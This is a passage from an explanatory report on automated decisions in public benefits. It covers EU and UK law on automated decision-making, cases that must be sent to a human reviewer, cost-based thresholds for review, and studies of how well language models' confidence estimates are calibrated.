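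Genicot welcomes the result but finds it awkward that a score's legal status now depends on how its buyer uses it. The same score of 85.96% could be a decision when one bank applies a strict cut-off and only one factor when another bank weighs it with other evidence. Yet the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how buyers will use the scores. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision as one solution, and notes that US law already requires such agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of later use.

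### From a bank's refusal to a caseworker's screen

According to Verfassungsblog, the SCHUFA judgment is likely to matter wherever one body, public or private, uses a score produced by another. A benefits agency that refuses claims on the strength of a fraud score from the tax authority is in a very similar position to the bank in that case. The judgment less clearly covers an agency that runs the model itself.

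A government lawyer could argue that it does not. The Court described the gap in protection as a problem in cases with three parties, and this case has only two. The agency that refuses the mother's claim also controls the model, so she can ask the agency to explain both the refusal and the model. On this view, a court should look only at the final refusal and ask whether a caseworker took part in it.

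This argument has some force, but the Court had already reached its conclusion from the wording of Article 22 before it turned to the gap. Its broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. The risk of circumvention is at least as great inside a single agency, which could escape the prohibition by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The practical difficulty Genicot raises mostly does not arise there, because an agency can find out from its own records how its staff use the recommendations.

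Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the broader view two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The Austrian employment service had developed an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The grouping would affect the support they were offered, but counsellors could change it. The data-protection authority banned the system in 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban, reasoning that the counsellors made the final decision. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that even though counsellors could change the result, the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what they did. It sent the case back to the lower court to establish the facts.

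The Court of Justice returned to automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but that case concerned the explanation a person can demand. Neither judgment gives a percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the AI output, is the obvious measure. It is a useful warning sign but easy to misread.

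Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 claims and caseworkers refuse 196 of them, an override rate of 2%. The caseworkers may be following the model blindly, or the claims may have been hopeless. To find out, the agency could have other caseworkers decide the same 200 claims without seeing the recommendations. If they refuse 190, the model is probably changing few outcomes. If they refuse only 120, about 76 people are being refused who would otherwise have received the benefit, and the agency could hardly deny that it draws strongly on the model. The Court did not require such a comparison in the SCHUFA case. The finding that a low score nearly always led to refusal was enough, so an agency with a 2% override rate risks having its model's recommendations treated as decisions even if a comparison would show that the model changes few outcomes.

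A flag is harder to classify than a recommendation. If a risk score leads a caseworker to ask an applicant for a second payslip, the score has not determined whether her claim is approved. But she may still lose the benefit if she cannot find the payslip. The SCHUFA test does not fit this case well, because it assumes that the person who receives the score then decides the claim without first requiring anything from the applicant.

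### The AI Act's category for public benefits

The AI Act of 2024 avoids much of this difficulty by classifying systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are lawful but subject to extra duties, including human oversight under Article 14. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or contractors and others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

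The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it evaluates eligibility for benefits, even if it does not grant or refuse them. Granting or refusing benefits is also sufficient. One example is a system that assesses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should receive and for how long, then makes a recommendation to a case handler. The handler's involvement does not change the classification because the system's purpose remains the same.

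For this reason, the override rate does not affect whether a model is high-risk under the AI Act. If caseworkers rejected half of a model's recommendations, the model would still be high-risk, though its recommendations would probably not be decisions under Article 22. A recital to the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a traditional rules engine that refuses the mother without any human involvement may fall outside the Act, but Article 22 still applies to it.

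"Essential" benefits include unemployment, sickness, housing, family and minimum income benefits, as well as healthcare and social services such as childcare. The Commission leaves out tax remission because it is not a benefit as such, even though it may help people financially. This is somewhat arbitrary from a family's point of view, because an AI system that assesses its claim to a cash payment is high-risk, while one that assesses its claim to tax relief of the same value falls outside point 5(a).

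### Narrow tasks, preparatory tasks and profiling

A system within point 5(a) can still be exempt from the high-risk duties under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly and insists that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

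| What the system does | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications that may contain inaccuracies or fraud, for a person to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility | High-risk | The answers materially influence the handler's decision |
| Assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth | High-risk | This is a decisive step towards access to care |
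| Names the body or person that should assess an application | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Uses anonymised data to match people with support services and pre-fill applications | Outside point 5(a) | It supports the delivery of services |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts without evaluating them |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
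| Translates an application | Exempt | Translation is necessary but not decisive |
| Transcribes and summarises an interview | Exempt | The handler was present and can check the summary |

Two of these examples matter for referral. A program that only identifies the office responsible for a claim is not high-risk, but one that assesses whether a claim needs a closer look is high-risk, even if a case handler decides whether to forward it. An agency that wants to stay out of the high-risk category would have to keep these functions separate, which may be difficult because sending a claim to a specialist disability unit can depend on a judgement about the applicant's condition.

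The exemption for summaries is less convincing. The Commission says elsewhere in the draft that sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" is not a narrow procedural task, and a summary sorts material this way when it leaves something out. In the Georgetown experiments, an older model's answers on SNAP had omissions of this kind, and a busy case handler might not go back to the original report to catch them. The exemption is sound only if the handler reads the relevant parts of that report.

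For the mother's claim, the result depends on how the agency connects its software. The Act lists turning a scanned payslip into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission would assess several linked AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision. A payslip reader that feeds a model recommending refusal would therefore lose its exemption.

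Whether a tool that compares a file with the policy manual is exempt depends partly on when it runs. The draft allows an exemption for systems that flag errors in finalised human work as quality assurance. Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant runs before a worker approves the case, so a similar tool in the EU would be hard to exempt on this ground. It looks much more like the Commission's high-risk example of a system that flags inaccurate applications. A tool that analysed closed cases and reported patterns of error, without proposing outcomes for live claims, would be more likely to qualify for the exemption.

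The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so any Annex III system that does so is high-risk, however minor its task. According to the European Commission, profiling requires some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling. But a statistical risk model that uses the mother's household and income to predict whether her claim contains an error would very likely be profiling.

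Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption. They must record their reasons, including why the system does not profile people, and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for this record, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. An agency buying an "assistant" that the seller describes as exempt would be wise to ask for the record too, because the agency knows better than the seller what its caseworkers will do with the output.

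### The draft guidelines and the delayed timetable

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. No final version appears to have come out by December 2026. The final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

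The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For Annex III systems, including those for public benefits, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. The new date applies even if the remaining standards are not ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, so providers should not count on another extension.

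The AI Act generally covers systems in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate final deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. An agency could therefore install a high-risk system in 2027, leave its design unchanged and have considerably longer to comply. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it is the more important protection for someone in the mother's position until the AI Act's duties begin.

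### The United Kingdom's change of rule

The UK kept the GDPR's prohibition after leaving the EU but no longer applies it to most decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

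Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These decisions require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. The same department can therefore face different rules for a claim that depends on payslips and one that depends on a medical report.

Under the reform's Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it. They are likely to ask whether the caseworker played a real part in the final decision, rather than whether the model's recommendation was itself a decision, which was the question raised in SCHUFA. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does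 or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The change is smaller than it sounds for the main national benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to decide claims and the old Article 22 had an exception for decisions authorised by law. It may be greater for a local council that runs its own support scheme without such a provision. Data-protection law no longer requires the council to find specific authority for automation, unless sensitive data are involved. But it does not give the council's computer the power to decide, so the ordinary rules on delegation still apply.

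Supporters of the British approach can point out that straightforward approvals need not wait for a person, and that agencies have less reason to employ someone merely to click "confirm". Its weakness is that the main safeguards depend on the applicant using them. An unauthorised automated refusal is unlawful under the EU rule even if the mother never complains, but under the British rule it can take effect first, and she has to ask for human review when she is already without the money.

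## Cases that must always go to a person

An agency can build in a review gate, a point that a case cannot pass until a person has examined it, so that human review does not depend on a refused applicant asking for it. The conditions that send a case to the gate are called triggers. Some are statistical, such as a low confidence score, and the agency can adjust them to suit its workload. Seven others should apply however high the score is, because the score measures, at best, how likely the output is to be right given the facts in the system. It can be high even when nobody entered a relevant fact or the agency lacks the necessary legal power.

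### Refusals and questions of judgement

An adverse decision is one that refuses, reduces, stops or reclaims a benefit. A person must review it because any mistake harms the applicant until someone corrects it, and she may not know about it. Software can detect outright refusals and cuts by checking whether the new amount is zero or lower than the household gets now. Partial refusals of new claims are harder to detect. A SNAP applicant does not ask for a particular sum, so if the system leaves out her rent and sets the benefit too low, the result looks like an approval. One remedy is to run the rules engine twice, once with the facts she stated and once with the facts the agency entered. If the agency's entries produce a lower benefit, a person reviews the case.

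Some rules leave a choice or an assessment to an official, such as whether a mother's extra shifts will recur or whether someone had good cause for missing an appointment. Software cannot reliably recognise such a rule from the case alone, so staff have to mark every such provision in the manual beforehand. The rules engine then stops whenever it reaches one. This fails if a programmer has replaced the assessment with a calculation. For example, a program that estimates monthly income by averaging the last two payslips and multiplying by 2.15 treats next month's pay as the same as last month's, and it never reaches a marked provision.

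### Gaps in the file

Cases with conflicting or missing evidence must go to a person, who can ask the applicant about it. Software can detect two different values for one fact, an empty field or a gap between pay dates. NACHC's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, Medicaid guidance from the US association of community health centres, advises that the system should then pause, ask for clarification or pass the case to a person, and never refuse by default. It also treats a lag of 30 to 90 days in outside records as a source of uncertainty. Software misses these problems when the extraction model picks one of two conflicting figures, or when the database stores an unknown income as zero, because the file then looks complete. The system should therefore keep every value with its source and store "unknown" separately from "zero".

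An applicant may also report something relevant that the form has no field for, such as a relative who has just moved out. The simplest way to catch these cases is to send every file that contains free text or an unclassified letter to an official. German tax law takes roughly this approach, since an entry in the field for additional information is reason enough for an official to handle the return. An agency could use a language model to filter out irrelevant text, such as thank-you notes, but the filter would then determine which facts an official sees. No check can catch such a fact if the form has no free-text box, or if the applicant mentioned it on the phone and nobody wrote it down.

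### Fraud, requests for a person and competence

Fraud requires intent, and a data match shows only that two records differ, as the mother's records could after an honest mistake. An accusation is also far more serious than an ordinary refusal, and a state can disqualify someone from SNAP for fraud only after a hearing or a court finding, unless the person gives up the right to a hearing. These cases are usually easy to detect because fraud scores and data matches are designed to raise suspicions. But a suspicion can take effect before anyone examines it, for example when a system automatically suspends a payment. It can also reach the caseworker presented as a routine request for documents, so that nobody knows there is an allegation to test.

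A request for a human should send the case to a person even if the file looks perfect, because the applicant may know about an error the file does not show. A language model can detect "I want to speak to someone" but may miss "I already sent you that" or a request in a language it handles badly. NACHC recommends letting the user control escalation. A button or telephone option that always works is safer than software that judges whether the applicant needs a person.

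Finally, a case must go to a person when it falls outside the body's competence, because the body has no authority to decide it even if the software's calculation is correct. Software can compare the applicant's address, work history and type of claim with a list of what the body may decide, but it will miss the problem if the form doesn't ask the relevant question, such as whether she has worked in another country. It may then report that she does not qualify when another institution should be deciding her claim.

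### How Germany, Finland and Canada write the rule

Germany's section 31a, in force since January 2017, does not list the reasons that require an official to handle a case. Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the authority has discretion over whether to automate. Section 31a also does not mention discretionary decisions, although other German rules do. For example, the rule on broadcasting fees in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows full automation only where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

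The better reading of *SGB X*, as published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, is that the need for discretion is itself a reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must consider every circumstance that matters in the individual case, including those in the applicant's favour, and its reasons for a discretionary decision must show what it took into account. These duties make it difficult for a social agency to argue that it may automate a discretionary refusal, although section 31a contains no general ban on automated refusals. The authority must normally hear people before interfering with their rights, but it may skip the hearing when it adjusts an income-based benefit to changed circumstances, which is one of the easiest decisions to automate.

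Under section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in Finlex's *434/2003* (2003), an authority may automate a decision only if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. For example, a caseworker could decide that a mother's shifts were a one-off and leave the rest to software. The software must follow processing rules drawn up in advance. A person who receives an automated refusal must be able to request a correction free of charge, and the authority may not automate its answer to that request.

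Finnish law permits automated refusals, and the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* mentions the right to have one reviewed. Some Finnish authorities are stricter. The National Land Survey of Finland sends a case to an officer if the decision would be negative or more information is needed, according to its *Automated decision-making*. Kela, the national benefits agency, automates decisions only where the issues are "completely indisputable", and its automated decisions do not use machine learning.

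Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies its requirement for a human decision to whole systems rather than individual cases. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the answers determine its impact level, from I to IV. The level depends on how seriously the decisions could affect matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and on how hard the effects would be to reverse. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

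Setting impact levels before launch makes the requirement easy to audit, because everyone knows in advance which systems need a person. But a level describes a system's decisions in general. A small supplement might count as moderate impact, so software could refuse it to a family that needs it to pay the rent. At level III, a person must approve even claims that nobody doubts. A Canadian department would still need triggers to send individual cases in lower-level systems to a person.

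### Software approves, a person refuses

Many agencies and insurers let software approve claims but allow only a person to refuse them. The usual justification is that a wrongful refusal leaves someone without help and forces them to appeal, whereas an applicant loses nothing by getting a correct approval quickly. Finnish law similarly requires a free correction procedure for automated decisions, except where the decision grants the claim and affects no one else. Finnish Customs may answer a request for review automatically if it grants the request, but an official must issue any adverse answer.

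The rule that a person must review refusals is especially common in prior authorisation, where a health insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. For *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (MACPAC) interviewed states and insurers that use automation. Those whose tools made decisions said the tools only approved requests or referred them to a clinician, although one state also issued automatic refusals for administrative reasons. By December 2025, six states had passed laws requiring a person to review every adverse decision by a health plan.

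In June 2026 MACPAC recommended a federal requirement throughout Medicaid that a person make any decision to refuse a service or authorise less than requested. The regulation for managed care, in which private plans run the coverage, already requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make these decisions, and MACPAC wants federal guidance to state that automation alone cannot make them. The regulation for fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly, has no equivalent, so MACPAC recommends amending it.

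The recommendation covers decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a particular treatment, but not decisions about eligibility for Medicaid. The main argument for human review of medical necessity is the clinician's expertise, which carries less weight when a refusal depends on adding up wages. MACPAC's concern about faulty programming applies equally to both kinds of decision. One advocate told the commission that a coding error in a state's algorithm had caused many people to be refused care. However, the commission reports that no study has compared rates of refusal, or of wrongful refusal, with and without automation. Its recommendation therefore rests on plausible risks and common practice rather than measured results.

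NACHC advises states to write contracts that prohibit fully automated refusals and terminations of eligibility, and to speed up approval when the evidence for an exemption is clear. Treating approvals and refusals differently suits Medicaid renewals better than SNAP, where the law reserves both for merit staff.

### Debts, delay and missing papers

A wrong automated approval can harm the applicant, because states must generally claim back SNAP overpayments even when the agency made the mistake. If software approved the mother on the wrongly converted income of $2,800, she would be overpaid by about $600 over a year in a state with a higher income ceiling. Under the assumed ceiling of $2,960, she might owe everything she received. Some of the worst failures of automated systems have involved wrongly raised debts.

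This is a good reason to let software approve only files that set off none of the other triggers, and to check a sample of approvals afterwards. The law can also protect people who accept a wrong payment in good faith. In Germany, the authority may not withdraw an unlawful approval if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. If the authority wrongly refused a benefit, it must normally correct the refusal even after the appeal deadline has passed, and pay up to four years of arrears. Under these rules, an automated approval is much less risky for an honest applicant than in SNAP.

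Delay is harder to deal with. If straightforward cases are processed automatically and doubtful ones wait for a person, people with complicated lives wait longest. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a humanitarian aid model, not yet trained on real data, that ranks households and builds a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. In a programme with a fixed budget, however, the money could run out before a reviewer reaches the end of the queue, and the households there would get nothing even though nobody had rejected them.

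SNAP's thirty-day and seven-day limits keep running while a case waits for human review, so the review needs its own deadline, early enough for the agency to meet the legal one. Reviewers should take urgent cases first. If they miss a deadline, the system should alert a supervisor rather than close the case. If the agency has too few reviewers, requiring a person to decide every refusal will only replace the harm from wrong decisions with harm from late ones.

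The most serious weakness of the asymmetric rule is that an agency can stop paying someone without recording a refusal. Kela automatically cancels certain benefits when a customer does not answer a request for information during an interim review. Even if it is indisputable that no answer arrived, the person may still qualify, or may never have received the letter. The state that told MACPAC about its automatic administrative refusals uses them for incomplete requests, among others. It tells the healthcare provider why and invites a new request. That is a reasonable safeguard for a clinic with office staff, but it would protect a family that has moved house less well.

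Laws that require human review can leave the same gap. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) finds that almost all the state laws it surveyed focus on reviews of medical necessity and may not cover administrative decisions. An agency can close the gap by requiring a person to review every case in which the applicant will receive less than she claimed or already gets, whether the system records the outcome as a refusal, a closure or a failure to renew.

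The review can be short when an applicant has not replied. The worker needs to check whether the letter went to the right address, whether the document is already in another file, and whether the agency can obtain the information itself. Agencies will object that many applicants never reply because they have found work or lost interest, and that reviewing all these files would waste scarce staff time. But if the worker finds nothing the agency can fix, the worker can close the case in a few minutes.

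### A short decision procedure

The order of the checks matters because a calculation is worth little if the body cannot decide the claim or the file is incomplete. An agency could use this sequence:

1. Check whether this body may decide the claim. If not, refer the claim to the competent authority with its filing date.
2. Send the case to a person if the applicant has asked for one or if anything suggests fraud.
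3. Look for missing or conflicting evidence and for facts outside the form. Ask the applicant about them, and send the case to a person if they remain unresolved or do not fit the form.
4. Send the case to a person if any rule that could change the result requires discretion or an assessment.
5. Apply the rules. Send the case to a person if the result is a refusal, a reduction, a demand for repayment or the closure of the case.
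6. Let the software approve the claim if the law allows it. Otherwise, pass it to an authorised official.

The software should continue through the remaining checks after it finds a trigger, so that the worker learns of every problem at once.

In the mother's case, the state agency has the authority to decide her SNAP claim, and her application for the children's health coverage is handled separately. She has not asked for a person to review her claim, and nothing suggests fraud. The missing payslip stops the case at step 3. The payslip in the file gives a monthly income of $2,881, below the assumed ceiling of $2,960. Without this check, software allowed to approve claims would have approved hers from that payslip alone.

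The agency helps her obtain the other payslip, which shows $1,460 and brings her income to $3,010. Step 4 sends the case to a worker because the result depends on whether the extra shifts will continue, and step 5 would too because the calculation produces a refusal. If she explains at the interview that the shifts were a one-off, the worker can use $2,881 and approve the claim. If the payslip never arrives, a worker still has to look at her file before the agency closes it.

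## Choosing the other cases for review: error estimates, thresholds and staff time

Once an agency has sent a person every case that involves a refusal, an incomplete file or a question of judgement, most of the remaining cases are approvals with complete files. Some of these are still wrong. If a worker enters the mother's monthly pay as $2,800 instead of $3,010, her file looks complete and the software approves her. Few agencies have the staff to recheck every approval, so most have to choose which ones to recheck. In SNAP, an authorised worker decides every claim anyway, so the agency chooses which claims get a second check before it issues benefits.

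### When a review is worth its cost

The standard way to choose comes from research on pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, the choice depends only on whether the probability is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between.

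Chow's rule treats declining as a fixed cost, but a benefits agency passes the case to a reviewer who also makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that the AI output is wrong and h the chance that the outcome is still wrong after review. Let C be the harm an error does and r the cost of a review, both in dollars. Letting the case through has an expected cost of pC. Reviewing it costs r for certain, plus hC for the errors that survive. The agency should therefore review the case when

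pC > r + hC, that is, when p > h + r/C.

Later work on passing cases to experts has the same structure. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests setting the cost of consulting an expert to the expert's error plus a fixed fee. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) concludes that one model should pass a case to another when the expected drop in error exceeds the cost of using the second model. This is the same inequality with h moved to the left.

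Suppose that a review takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, so r is $5. The possible error is a forgotten rent deduction that would cost the family $800 over the approval period, and 1% of reviewed cases are still wrong. The threshold is

0.01 + 5/800 = 0.01625, or 1.625%.

A case with a 2% chance of this error has an expected cost of $16 without review and $13 with it, so the agency should review it. At 1%, the expected cost is $8 without review and $13 with it, so the agency should not review the case. The threshold is low because ten minutes of work costs much less than the $800 error. Even if a system were right 98% of the time, the agency would still need to review its decisions.

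If the possible error is instead a single overpayment of $50, the threshold becomes 0.01 + 5/50, or 11%. If the agency applied 1.625% to everything, it would review a file with a 5% chance of this error, at an expected cost of $5.50 (including errors that remain after review), to avoid an expected loss of $2.50. If it applied 11% to everything, it would not review a file with a 10% chance of the $800 error, at an expected cost of $80 instead of $13 with review. A single threshold therefore wastes staff time on small errors or misses large ones, and any threshold between the two does some of both.

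The formula makes C look more objective than it is. A $600 debt hurts a poor family more than a $600 loss hurts a state. An agency worried about its payment error rate may also count only the errors that affect that rate, which sets C to zero for a wrongful refusal. This is another reason to require human review of refusals whatever the score.

The formula also depends on how good the review is. If h is as high as p, as when a reviewer simply accepts the output, even a free review achieves nothing. Better information can lower h. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) allows the system to buy information for the expert, and finds that a source is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. For example, a $2 wage-record match that lowered h from 1% to 0.5% on an $800 error would be worth buying, because it would reduce the expected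 loss by $4. The right source can also change which expert is the better choice, so a junior worker with the wage record might be preferable to a senior one without it.

### Estimating the chance of an error

An agency can look up what a reviewer's time costs, but it has to estimate p. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of methods that let a model abstain, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system has estimated its probabilities from data, as any real benefits system would. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also found that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer.

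Error estimates are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of error turn out to be wrong. An agency can test this by having experienced staff decide a sample of closed cases again and comparing the results with the estimates. If the threshold for review is low, the test needs a large sample. In a sample of 300 cases, a true error rate of 1% would produce about three errors and a rate of 3% about nine, so a count of five or six could easily come from either. The difference matters because, with a threshold of 1.625%, the agency should review cases with a 3% error rate but not those with a 1% error rate.

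An agency that can review only a fixed number of cases can use less precise error estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the scores often only need to put cases in the right order. But if the agency ranks cases only by their chance of error, a likely $50 mistake comes ahead of a less likely $800 one.

Agreement between repeated runs is another source of evidence. If a language model reads the same file five times and produces three different incomes, the file probably contains something ambiguous. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two versions of this check, comparing several models or giving a single model slightly altered copies of the case. Disagreement is a good reason for review, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Five runs that use last year's income limit will produce the same wrong answer, and all five may also accept the mother's wrongly converted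 $2,800.

A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction when a case is unlike any in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of unfamiliarity novelty and treat it as a separate reason to abstain. For example, a model trained almost entirely on wage earners' files might receive a claim from a fisherman who earns a share of each catch. Many common kinds of model learn only how features relate to outcomes, so they cannot detect that a file is unusual. A separate program can compare each new file with the past cases and send the unusual ones to a person.

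Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an agency has 999 past cases with known right answers. It scores how badly the model did on each, for example as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and takes the 950th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new case, it scores each possible answer the same way and keeps those at or below the cutoff. If only "eligible" remains, the case can proceed. If both answers remain, or neither does, the case goes to a person. The answers kept will include the right one at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model's probabilities are, but a poor model will leave more cases with both answers.

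The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. This stops being true when USDA adjusts benefit amounts in October, or when a factory closes and a different group of people starts applying.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% guarantee applies to all cases together, not separately to those that skip review. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases keep both answers and 600 keep one. The first 400 cannot count as errors, because one of their two answers must be right. All 50 errors that the guarantee allows could therefore be among the other 600, an error rate of 8.3% in the cases that no person examines.

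Learning to defer takes account of the reviewer's accuracy as well as the model's. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's answer. It refers a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the cost rule when reviews are free (r = 0), under which the agency should review whenever p is above h. The system may therefore keep a case that is hard for the model if it is even harder for the reviewers.

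A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. Their system sends fewer cases to an expert whose recent results are poor. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it outperformed methods that ignore time on three tasks: image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech.

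A benefits agency would find this hard to copy, because it may not learn for months whether a reviewer was right. Under this approach, if tiredness raises h from 1% to 4%, the threshold for an $800 error rises from 1.625% to 4.625%, so a family whose file arrives late in the shift is less likely to get a review. Giving the reviewer a break or a shorter shift would be fairer to that family.

### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

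The simplest way to estimate p is to prompt the language model for its confidence in its answer, but recent studies suggest that this number is weak evidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. On one hard task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. An agency that relied on such numbers would review too many simple files and too few difficult ones.

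Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

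But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, so an agency cannot assume that a cheaper version of a well-calibrated model is also well calibrated. The problem may be worse for an agency that runs a small model on its own computers to keep payslips private. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

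Greater capability does not remove the problem either. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, though they tended to be higher for the problems it did settle. Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because it would tend to choose those where it overestimated its chances. Mathematical research is also very different from reading payslips. But the result is consistent with stated confidence being more useful for ranking cases than as a probability.

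None of these studies tests calibration as precisely as the cost rule requires. Both Michael and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate calibration error by grouping answers into bands ten percentage points wide, so 91% and 99% confidence fall into the same band. The agency in the $800 example needs to distinguish 98% from 99%. It could instead treat "99% sure" as a label and measure how often its own files with that label turn out to be wrong. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changed the model.

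### Higher accuracy and wider gaps

A model that abstains when it is unsure usually becomes more accurate on the cases it keeps, but the improvement may go mainly to people it already served well. For example, if 900 applicants have regular wages and 100 have irregular earnings, and the model learned mostly from the first group, that group may get most of the improvement.

| | Regular wages | Irregular earnings | All |
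|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors before abstaining | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Accuracy before abstaining | 92% | 84% | 91.2% |
| Cases sent to a person | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Errors among those cases | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Accuracy on the cases kept | 97.8% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy rises by about five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 8 points to more than 14. The gap grows because the model's uncertainty estimates help identify errors for regular wages, which are common in its training data, but not for irregular earnings, where it often gives wrong results with high confidence. Even if reviewers correct every error they receive, 2% of the regular-wage group and 15% of the irregular-earnings group still end up with the wrong result. An agency that published only the overall figure would report an improvement without showing the wider gap.

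The opposite pattern also harms people. If the model's estimates are uncertain for nearly everyone with irregular earnings, nearly all of their cases go to a human reviewer. The decisions may be more accurate, but these applicants wait longer and answer more questions than others. The agency has to measure errors, review rates and waiting times separately for each group to detect either problem.

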